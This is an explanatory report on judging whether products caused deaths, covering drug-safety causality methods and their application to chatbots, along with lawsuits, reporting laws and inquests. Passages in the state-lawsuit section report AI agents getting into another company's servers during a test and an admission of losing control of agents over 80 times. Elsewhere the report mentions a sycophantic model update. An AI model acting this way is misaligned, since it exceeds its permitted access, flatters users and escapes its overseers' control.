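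### Inadmissible does not mean uninformative

Someone who is not on a jury can consider all of this evidence, though some of it deserves little weight. Suppose that after a publicized death, 80 percent of companies with a defective chatbot add parental controls, and so do 60 percent of companies without one, because parents and politicians demand them either way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so adding the controls would raise the probability of a defect from 20 percent to only 25 percent. An admission of fault by someone who has read the logs could justify a much larger increase, even in a province whose courts must ignore it.

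Because of these exclusions, a federal jury may clear a chatbot company without learning that the company later fixed the disputed feature or paid another family over the same complaint. The verdict is still good evidence, because jurors hear experts and see documents that the public doesn't, but outsiders still have reason to consider the evidence the jury never heard.

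## How do drug regulators judge a product from case reports?

Drug regulators treat a case report as a reason to investigate. They examine the case, check whether there are unusually many similar ones, and then consult studies that compare people who took the drug with people who did not. American law can require a warning while those studies are still under way.

Regulators need case reports because the trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. Far more people take a drug once it is on sale, including people who have other illnesses or take other drugs. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the regulator. According to Practical Neurology, the FDA used to process about six million reports a year across several databases. On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.

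### What a good report contains

FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, which dates from 2005, lists what investigators should try to find out:

- what happened, and how long after the patient started the drug
- the dose, the dates and the lot number
- any other medicines, including ones the patient had recently stopped
- the patient's age, earlier illnesses, family history and other risk factors
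- how doctors made the diagnosis, and how the patient fared afterward
- what happened when the patient stopped the drug or started it again

Many reports fall well short of this. The FDA warns that its database contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that nobody has verified the information in them, and that each one reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions.

The last item on the list is often the most useful. Specialists call stopping the drug a dechallenge and restarting it a rechallenge. A rash that fades after a patient stops taking a drug may have been about to fade anyway, but if it also returns after a restart, coincidence becomes a much poorer explanation. Suppose that a rash with some other cause has a 1 in 5 chance of fading in the week after the patient stops the drug, and a 1 in 20 chance of returning in the week after a restart. Both would happen by coincidence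 in only 1 of 100 cases. If both happen in 80 of 100 cases when the drug is the cause, the likelihood ratio is 80, far higher than that of any corporate admission discussed so far.

Someone who has died cannot recover after stopping the drug or fall ill again after restarting it, so investigators can at best look for a record of earlier symptoms. If a patient's suicidal thoughts eased during a break from the drug and returned when the patient resumed it, that is evidence that the drug caused the thoughts, and some indirect evidence that it caused a later death. Doctors could not ethically restart a drug just to see whether such thoughts came back.

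### Scoring a single case

Several scales turn this kind of reasoning into a verdict. The two most common are the Naranjo score and a set of categories from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the WHO's drug-monitoring program from Sweden. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, set out the six WHO-UMC categories:

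- Certain: the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient responded to stopping the drug as one would expect. The event must also be a specific, recognized medical problem, and a restart must confirm the link if the assessor thinks one necessary.
- Probable: the timing is reasonable, another explanation is unlikely, and the patient responded reasonably to stopping the drug.
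- Possible: the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.
- Conditional: the assessor needs more data or is still examining it.
- Unassessable: the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it.

The top two categories both depend on how the patient responded to stopping the drug. On a strict reading, then, a death can't be rated above "possible", however suspicious it looks.

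Researchers at the University of Toronto published the Naranjo score in 1981. It has ten questions, and answering "do not know" to any of them scores zero. The table shows the scoring for two invented patients. One developed a rash on an antibiotic, recovered after stopping it and got the rash again after restarting. The other had a history of depression and died by suicide a month after starting a new drug that other reports had already linked to suicide.

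| Question | Yes | No | Rash | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
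| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 9 | 3 |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful". The rash is therefore a definite reaction and the suicide a possible one. Even if investigators could rule out every other explanation for the suicide, it would score only 6. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and liver damage, allows the two points for a restart to be given without one, but only when the drug is already well known to cause the reaction and restarting would be unethical,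 so a newly suspected reaction doesn't qualify.

The scales are little help in judging whether a drug caused irreversible harm. Selvaraj, Chairez and colleagues (2013), in *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*, collected 37 cases of hepatosplenic T-cell lymphoma, a rare and usually fatal cancer, in people with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease. Most of the patients were men under 40. The researchers applied three scales to every drug the patients had taken, and none of the drugs scored above "possible", partly because stopping and restarting a drug cannot test whether it caused a cancer. The Naranjo and WHO scales also rated ordinary antibiotics as possible causes, so the rating did little to separate them from the main suspects. The label of one main suspect, infliximab, had nonetheless carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label,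 since 2006.

Trained assessors also disagree about the same case. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had four experienced assessors judge 48 suspected drug reactions, with two applying each method to each case. Pairs who used the WHO-UMC categories reached the same verdict in 34 cases. Pairs who used a newer flowchart from Liverpool agreed in only 22, and the assessors said they weren't sure how to proceed with the flowchart when the patient had died. The FDA recommends no particular scale and says it is rarely possible to know with much certainty whether a product caused an individual event.

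### Counting reports

Regulators next look for a signal, a pattern in case reports that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. Sometimes one report is enough, such as when the harm returned after the patient restarted the drug, or when it hardly ever happens to people who don't take the drug. Suicide is too common among people who don't take the drug for one report to be enough, so regulators look for a disproportionate number of reports.

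The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). To calculate it, an analyst sorts every report in the database into four groups. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of suicidal thoughts or behavior | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected drug | $a$ = 40 | $b$ = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | $c$ = 2,000 | $d$ = 198,000 | 200,000 |

The ratio compares the share of suicidal events in the two rows:

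$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{40/1{,}000}{2{,}000/200{,}000} = \frac{4\%}{1\%} = 4.$$

*Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* applied a common rule, under which there is a signal when at least three cases are reported, the PRR is at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts differ from what would be expected by chance. It is about 89 in this example, and the drug easily qualifies for investigation.

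However, a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of suicidal behavior. Relative risk is the rate of a harm among people exposed to a product divided by the rate among comparable people who are not. Calculating it requires the number of people who took the drug and were not harmed, and those people file no reports, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out.

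The ratio can change even when the risk of suicide stays the same. If the manufacturer coated the pill to prevent nausea and 500 of the 960 other reports disappeared, the 40 suicidal events would make up 8 percent of the drug's reports, and the PRR would double to 8. If the drug instead caused 3,000 additional reports of liver damage, the suicidal events would fall to 1 percent and the signal would disappear, even though the drug would be much more dangerous.

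### Missing reports and extra ones

Most harms are never reported to the regulator, and nobody knows how many are missing. Publicity and lawsuits increase reporting. For example, a doctor who has read about a suspected side effect is more likely to notice and report it.

Suppose two million people take a drug, and 15 in every 100,000 comparable people die by suicide each year. This suicide rate is the base rate, which is how often the harm happens among comparable people whether or not they use the product. Even if the drug is harmless, about 300 of its users will die by suicide in a year. If people report one death in ten, the regulator receives 30 reports. A drug that doubled the suicide rate would produce 60 at the same reporting rate, but so would a harmless drug if a television documentary persuaded people to report one death in five.

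Comparing the reports with the base rate can still mislead. The dangerous drug has 60 reported deaths against 300 expected, so it looks safe even though 600 people have died. The FDA therefore advises that a reporting rate below the base rate doesn't show that a drug is safe, but a rate above it can be a strong warning because many cases go unreported.

Regulators often don't know how many people use a drug. They may have to estimate the number from prescriptions, which don't show how many people took it or for how long. The FDA therefore says that reporting rates "can by no means be considered incidence rates", meaning the true rates at which harms occur.

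GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, such as Wegovy, show how publicity can affect the number of reports. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found that reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior among users of weight-loss drugs clustered in the most recent years, when use was growing quickly and regulators and journalists were paying attention. It also found a signal for completed suicide with liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, based on only 14 deaths. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, which used European data, suggests that safety alerts may have caused a temporary spike in reports.

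Analysts can reduce these distortions by choosing a better comparison. For example, *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared reports about semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, only with reports about two other diabetes drugs. People who take those drugs have more in common with semaglutide users than people who take antibiotics or heart pills do. Even with a better comparison, the reports still leave out people who took the drugs and came to no harm.

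### From a signal to a cause

The usual guide to the remaining step is a 1965 lecture by Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who had helped link smoking to lung cancer. He proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The FDA's guidance doesn't name him, but most of his considerations appear in it or in the agency's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011).

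| Hill's consideration | What it means | Counterpart in FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The harm is much more common among exposed people | Relative risk |
| Consistency | Different studies in different places agree | Agreement across data sources |
| Specificity | The exposure leads to one particular harm | None |
| Temporality | The exposure came first | Timing |
| Gradient | More exposure brings more harm | Response to dose |
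| Plausibility | There is a believable mechanism | Fit with the drug's known effects |
| Coherence | The link fits what is known about the disease | None |
| Experiment | Changing the exposure changes the harm | Trials; stopping and restarting |
| Analogy | Similar exposures do similar harm | Effects of related drugs |

Hill did not mean these as a checklist. Only temporality is essential, because a cause can't come after its effect. An association can be causal even if it is weak or nobody yet understands its mechanism. Specificity is a poor guide for a product like tobacco, which causes many diseases.

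A strong association matters mainly because it helps to rule out other explanations. If people who take a drug are 20 percent more likely to be depressed than those who don't, some other small difference between the two groups could explain it. If they are ten times as likely, that other difference would have to be so large that someone would probably have noticed it.

The FDA also weighs factors unrelated to causation, such as how serious the harm is compared with the disease, whether doctors can prevent the harm, and whether patients have other treatments. A regulator may therefore accept a suspected risk in a cancer drug but not in a hay fever pill, even when the evidence of causation is equally strong.

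### Why a warning doesn't require proof

Newer prescription drugs, like the older ones discussed earlier, must carry a warning about a hazard even before anyone has proved that they cause it. The only difference is that for newer drugs the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires reasonable evidence of a "causal" association.

Regulators use this low standard partly because proof can take years or never arrive. The FDA considers trials impractical in almost all cases for studying harms that affect fewer than about one person in 2,000 to 3,000. If a drug doubled a risk of 1 in 3,000, a trial with 3,000 people in each group would find, on average, two cases among those who took the drug and one among those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. If regulators waited for proof, patients would go on taking the drug without knowing about the suspicion.

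A warning also leaves the drug on sale, so patients can still decide with their doctors that it is worth the risk. A contraindication, which tells doctors not to use a drug in certain patients, requires more evidence. If it is based on observed harms, the FDA ordinarily expects the causal link to be well established.

However, warnings also have drawbacks. American doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people after the FDA warned about suicidal behavior, and researchers still disagree about whether untreated depression then led to deaths.

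### Four warnings about suicide

Case reports of suicidal behavior are especially hard to interpret when the drug treats a condition that itself raises the risk. Reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking newer antidepressants date from 1990, but depression could explain them. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 short trials of nine antidepressants, involving more than 4,400 children and teenagers. It had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the possible suicidal events without knowing who had taken the drug. About 4 percent of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent of those on a placebo.

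Randomization made the two groups similarly depressed at the start, so depression could not explain the difference. The FDA ordered a boxed warning that year and later extended it to young adults. Nobody in the pediatric trials died by suicide, so the trials established a risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior, not of death. Individual cases are hard to judge because about half of the young people who became suicidal on the drug would have done so on a placebo, and their case reports might look exactly like the others.

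The quit-smoking drug varenicline, sold as Chantix, had the opposite outcome. After reports of depression, aggression and suicide, the FDA ordered a boxed warning in 2009. But people who quit smoking often become irritable or depressed without taking any drug, and smokers already have more mental illness than non-smokers. The FDA required the manufacturer to run a trial large enough to separate these explanations. The trial, called EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half with a history of mental illness, to varenicline, another drug, a nicotine patch or a placebo.

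Among EAGLES participants without a history of psychiatric illness, 1.3 percent of those on varenicline had a serious psychiatric problem, compared with 2.4 percent on the placebo. Among those with such a history, the figures were 6.5 and 4.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016. Psychiatric problems were common enough for the trial to settle the question about them, but it was much too small to measure the risk of suicide. The only participant who died by suicide was taking the placebo.

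No trial of that size exists for isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne. The FDA added a warning about depression and suicide in 1998, and by May 2000 it knew of 37 suicides among American users. Some patients' depression had lifted when they stopped the drug and returned when they restarted, which is about the strongest evidence case reports can provide. But severe acne can itself make teenagers miserable. Swedish researchers followed 5,756 people who had taken the drug and found that their rate of suicide attempts was 57 percent above normal in the year before treatment and 78 percent above normal during treatment and the following six months. The American warning remains in place, although it is unclear whether the drug contributed to that small rise or the patients' distress was growing anyway.

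GLP-1 drugs are the most recent example. Their weight-loss versions carried a warning about suicidal behavior from the start because regulators had seen reports of it with older weight-loss medicines. The FDA began an investigation in July 2023 after receiving such reports about the GLP-1 drugs themselves. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found a signal for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide in the WHO's database. The signal disappeared without the reports that also mentioned antidepressants. That could mean semaglutide is riskier for depressed people, or simply that depressed people have more suicidal thoughts.

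The FDA found no link when it first reviewed the trials, but each trial had too few cases for a reliable answer. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, depression or psychosis. It also compared 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started a different kind of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning. The European analysis mentioned above also concluded that the evidence doesn't support a consistent link, but recommended trials designed to look for one.

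Case reports looked alarming for antidepressants, varenicline and GLP-1 drugs. Regulators then relied on comparison groups to decide whether to warn about each one. The comparisons supported a warning for antidepressants but not for varenicline or GLP-1 drugs.

### What carries over to chatbots

Investigators could use much of this method for chatbots. They could record when a person began using the product, how heavily they used it, what illnesses they already had and what else was going on in their life. They could also remove duplicate reports, which matters when one death produces a lawsuit and many news stories. In some ways the evidence would be better than for drugs, because a chat log shows what the user received and when, whereas patients sometimes forget to take their pills.

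The Naranjo score would be less useful. Suppose someone with a history of depression dies by suicide after months of heavy chatbot use. The case would get two points for timing and one for objective evidence, and lose one for the depression. With no conclusive earlier reports, the total would be 2, or "possible". Most such deaths would get a similar score, whatever the chatbot had written. The score is more promising for psychosis and delusions because people can recover from them. If a user's delusions faded during a break from the chatbot and returned when they resumed using it, that would be evidence of causation, though weaker than the same pattern with a drug and a rash. People often stop using a chatbot when they enter a hospital, start medication or get some sleep, and any of these could explain the recovery.

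Dose is harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug. The same pill gives everyone the same chemical, but people who spend an hour with the same chatbot may have completely different conversations. Users also influence what the chatbot says. Someone who is already thinking about suicide is more likely to bring it up, so conversations about suicide will be correlated with later harm even if the chatbot has no effect. Doctors face a similar problem when sicker patients take higher doses, but they record why they prescribed those doses.

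Frequent updates also make chatbots harder to judge from case reports. The FDA's review of GLP-1 drugs took two and a half years, during which the drugs stayed the same. Chatbots change so often that a study of similar length would describe products that no longer exist. A short-lived fault could also be hard to detect in yearly totals. If an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 doubled the risk of some harm for one week, the number of cases that year would rise by only about 2 percent, and investigators could not tell why from reports that named only "ChatGPT". They would need the exact version, much as they need a drug's lot number.

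One advantage of sudden updates is that when a company withdraws a faulty version, millions of people stop using it on the same day. If some harm became more common when the version appeared and less common after it was withdrawn, that would be a dechallenge on a huge scale. But someone would have to be counting the harm week by week to detect the change.

No comparable reporting system exists for chatbots. The FDA's new database covers drugs, vaccines, medical devices, tobacco, food, cosmetics and veterinary medicines, but not general-purpose chatbots. News reports and lawsuits are a poor substitute because they consist almost entirely of the worst outcomes. An analyst who calculated a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) from them would find that suicides and killings made up most of the reports about chatbots, but this would show only which kinds of cases journalists and lawyers look for.

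The missing denominator, by contrast, should be easier to supply for chatbots than for drugs, because AI companies know how many accounts are active each week and how long people spend on them. A regulator with access to those figures and to health records could copy the GLP-1 study by comparing new users of one chatbot with similar new users of another. This could show whether one chatbot is more dangerous than the other, but not whether chatbots in general are dangerous, since both groups would be using one.

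## What can regulators and coroners do before causation is proved?

A state can sue a company for misleading the public about a product's safety without proving that the product killed anyone. Other laws require companies to report deaths when they suspect their products played a part. Coroners and accident investigators can name a cause without holding anyone liable. From December 9, 2026, courts in the European Union are due to presume causation in some cases where proof is excessively difficult.

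### Suing over safety claims

Consumer protection law prohibits companies from misleading people or treating them unfairly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US law, regards a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to show that the claim injured anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. States have similar laws, and many allow a fine for every violation.

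On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped people plan violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. The states share lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not eight independent sources of evidence.

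Arkansas is seeking to fine OpenAI $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. It is also seeking refunds, damages and an order stopping OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The basic fine depends only on what OpenAI told the public, but Arkansas would still have to show causation to get the extra fine and the damages, because those depend on harm.

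OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also said it wanted policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company".

### How the states use OpenAI's own words

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, with the words "Built with safety in mind", News From The States reported. The first numbered paragraph of *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) reads, in full, "Not so." The state also cites a LinkedIn advertisement that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land.

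The advertisement is probably the more useful of the two to the state. American courts let companies make vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, and nearly any company could say it built its product with safety in mind. "Always-on" is a testable factual claim. OpenAI had already conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a state could use that concession to argue that the protections were not always on, without having to show that anyone died as a result. OpenAI could answer that it hid nothing because it had published the weakness itself, although a parent who saw the advertisement may never have read the post.

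Florida used the deaths of Adam Raine and the victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University as illustrations. The accused gunman in the shooting allegedly used ChatGPT. But the state also sued for negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It will have to prove that ChatGPT caused harm to win on those claims. Its deception claim could succeed with much less proof. For example, the complaint cites an international study that found errors or misrepresentations in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events. The study bears on whether OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability, and it involves no injury.

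Iowa's petition cites lawsuits in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide or gave their son fatal advice about drugs, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Repeating these allegations adds no evidence about the deaths.

When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suit, she quoted a recent remark by Altman, who had said that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. She said that the attorneys general refused to accept that. Altman had conceded that AI would do some harm, as anyone might about cars or medicines, but had not identified any harm ChatGPT had done.

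Some of OpenAI's admissions in these cases have nothing to do with deaths. The eight states cite its statements about AI agents that got into another company's servers during a security test in July 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, relies on OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. These admissions may help show that OpenAI overstated its safety precautions, but they are not evidence about what ChatGPT did to a distressed user.

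### Demands for documents

Regulators need even less evidence to investigate than to sue. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information merely because it suspects a violation or wants assurance that there isn't one.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how AI chatbots affect children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had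 received similar demands, according to Axios.

New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

These demands matter because internal records could show what outsiders can't find out, such as how often safeguards failed and what staff knew when they wrote the advertisements. None of the demands is a finding against a company.

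### Reports that are not confessions

A company has little reason to tell a regulator about a suspicious death if the report will count as a confession. Two US rules deal with this problem.

A medical device manufacturer must report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns of information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Under section 803.16 of the FDA's rules, the report is not necessarily an admission that the device did so, and the company may deny that it is one.

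Companies that make or sell consumer products must report certain hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. Under section 1115.12 of the agency's rules, they should not wait until they are certain, and they may deny in the report itself that the product is defective or dangerous. Neither the reporting requirement nor section 1115.12 keeps a report out of court, but a company that files one can still dispute the cause.

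Such a report is much weaker evidence of causation than a voluntary admission would be, because the company must file it on a suspicion and can face penalties for staying silent. It is mainly useful to a regulator who collects many reports and looks for a signal among them, as drug regulators do.

Neither system fits a general-purpose chatbot well. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a medical device, and it is unclear whether software on its own is a consumer product under the safety statute. Newer laws mention AI, but their definitions of the harms companies must report differ widely.

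| Law | What triggers a report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Information reasonably suggesting that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Yes |
| US consumer product rules | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | An established or reasonably likely causal link to a serious incident; for a death, a suspected link | Not in practice, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules |
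| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | None; companies file annual counts | Yes, but the first reports are due in July 2027 |

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients for treatment. If someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was responsible, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. For most other serious incidents, the provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the limit is 15 days. A provider that reports on that basis comes closer to conceding causation than a company that files an American device report.

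Most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, and in 2026 the EU agreed to delay the high-risk rules, for most uses until December 2027. Article 55, which is more relevant to ChatGPT, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or another listed harm, so a company that denies any causal link may also deny that it has anything to report.

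California's SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophes. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not ordinarily count as a critical safety incident. Neither would the killing of eight people by someone who had used a chatbot, unless the developer had also lost control of the model.

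SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and from July 2027 they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. These reports won't include what happened to any user. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam Raine's chats alone would have added more than 100 referrals to such a count.

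### The Molly Russell inquest

An inquest can examine one death in detail and reach a conclusion about its cause. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She had also seen such material on Pinterest, an image-sharing site.

At the inquest in September 2022, a Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. An executive from Meta, Instagram's owner, apologized for some posts that had broken its rules but maintained that most of the posts she was shown were safe. Neither company conceded that it had caused her death.

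The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found it likely that the material had harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". He noted that algorithms had shown her some of it without her asking.

Walker applied the ordinary inquest standard, and he did not find that Molly would have lived if she had never seen the posts. He also did not compare her with similar teenagers, so his conclusion is evidence about one child and shows little about how much Instagram raises the risk for others. His conclusion was still far better informed than most public claims about technology and suicide, because he had the posts, testimony from the companies and evidence from a child psychiatrist.

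In England and Wales, a coroner's conclusion must not appear to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. But a coroner can send a report to anyone with the power to prevent similar deaths. Walker sent his report to the government and several companies, including Meta and Pinterest, and suggested separate platforms for adults and children. Recipients must reply within 56 days but don't have to do what the coroner suggests.

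### Tumbler Ridge

British Columbia's coroners have announced an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge deaths. An inquest jury can recommend changes but cannot find anyone legally responsible.

Such a jury could examine a factual dispute that Altman's apology left open. In a statement, British Columbia's attorney general accused OpenAI of failing to tell the police about "explicit, flagged threats". OpenAI had told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a threat can be explicit without being imminent, and reading the messages would show how much the descriptions differ. But the jury may struggle to hear from the reviewers, because a provincial summons is hard to enforce against people in California.

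The province also sued OpenAI in September 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. An inquest would not decide that suit.

### How accident investigators word a cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to prevent more of them, and under its rules it does not assign blame. It ends most investigations with a statement of "probable cause", often followed by contributing factors.

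In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car off course because of the system's limitations, and the driver not responding because he relied too much on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention as a contributing factor. It separately attributed the severity of his injuries partly to a crash cushion that the state had not repaired after an earlier accident.

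This format suits deaths with several causes. The NTSB could name both Autopilot and the driver's game-playing as causes without working out anyone's share of the blame. Federal law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can name a probable cause without deciding who owes damages.

No comparable agency investigates deaths linked to chatbots. If one did, it could report that a safeguard had failed, that the user was already ill and that nobody acted on a warning. It could then recommend that each company with a similar product make a change.

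### When courts may presume the cause

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than any of these measures because it can make a company pay compensation. It is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. Older products stay under the previous directive, so lawyers will probably argue over whether an updated chatbot counts as a new product.

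The person suing must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive offers help at several points:

- Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
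- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the person suing shows they are likely.

The company can rebut every one of these presumptions.

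Suppose a family shows that a chatbot's crisis alerts were broken while their son was using it, before he died by suicide. They might argue that suicide is the kind of harm that typically follows from such a fault. The company would reply that most people who never see an alert come to no harm, and that suicide has many other causes. If the court agreed with the company, the family could still rely on the last presumption, but only by showing that the broken alerts had likely caused his death.

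The effect of that presumption depends on the standard of proof each country already requires. In Ireland, a civil claimant has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so having to show that causation is "likely" may not be much easier. In Germany, judges ordinarily have to be fully convinced, so the presumption could decide a case.

While the EU was drafting the directive, industry associations argued that the presumptions came close to reversing the burden of proof, that companies would pay for harms they had not caused, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets and encourage speculative lawsuits. The European Commission replied that companies hold most of the evidence about complex products, that injured people can't be expected to explain how an AI system works, and that a company with good evidence can rebut a presumption.

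The dispute is partly about which mistakes are worse. Suppose 100 families each have a claim in which causation is 60 percent likely, and neither side can find better evidence. A court that demands near certainty rejects all 100 claims, including about 60 from families whose relatives were harmed by the product. If the court applies the presumption instead, it compensates all 100 families, but companies pay in about 40 cases where they caused no harm.

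The Commission's reply is convincing about defects, because a company can produce its test results and logs. It is weaker about causation in a suicide. To rebut the presumption of causation, a company would have to show that the person would probably have died anyway, and it may learn no more about that from its records than the family already knows.

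## What does research show about chatbots and suicide, psychosis or violence?

Chatbots sometimes give bad answers to people in crisis, and doctors have described patients whose delusions a chatbot reinforced. Randomized trials with ordinary users have found little change in wellbeing. No published study appears to have compared the suicide rate of chatbot users with that of similar people who don't use them, so nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. There is even less research on violence.

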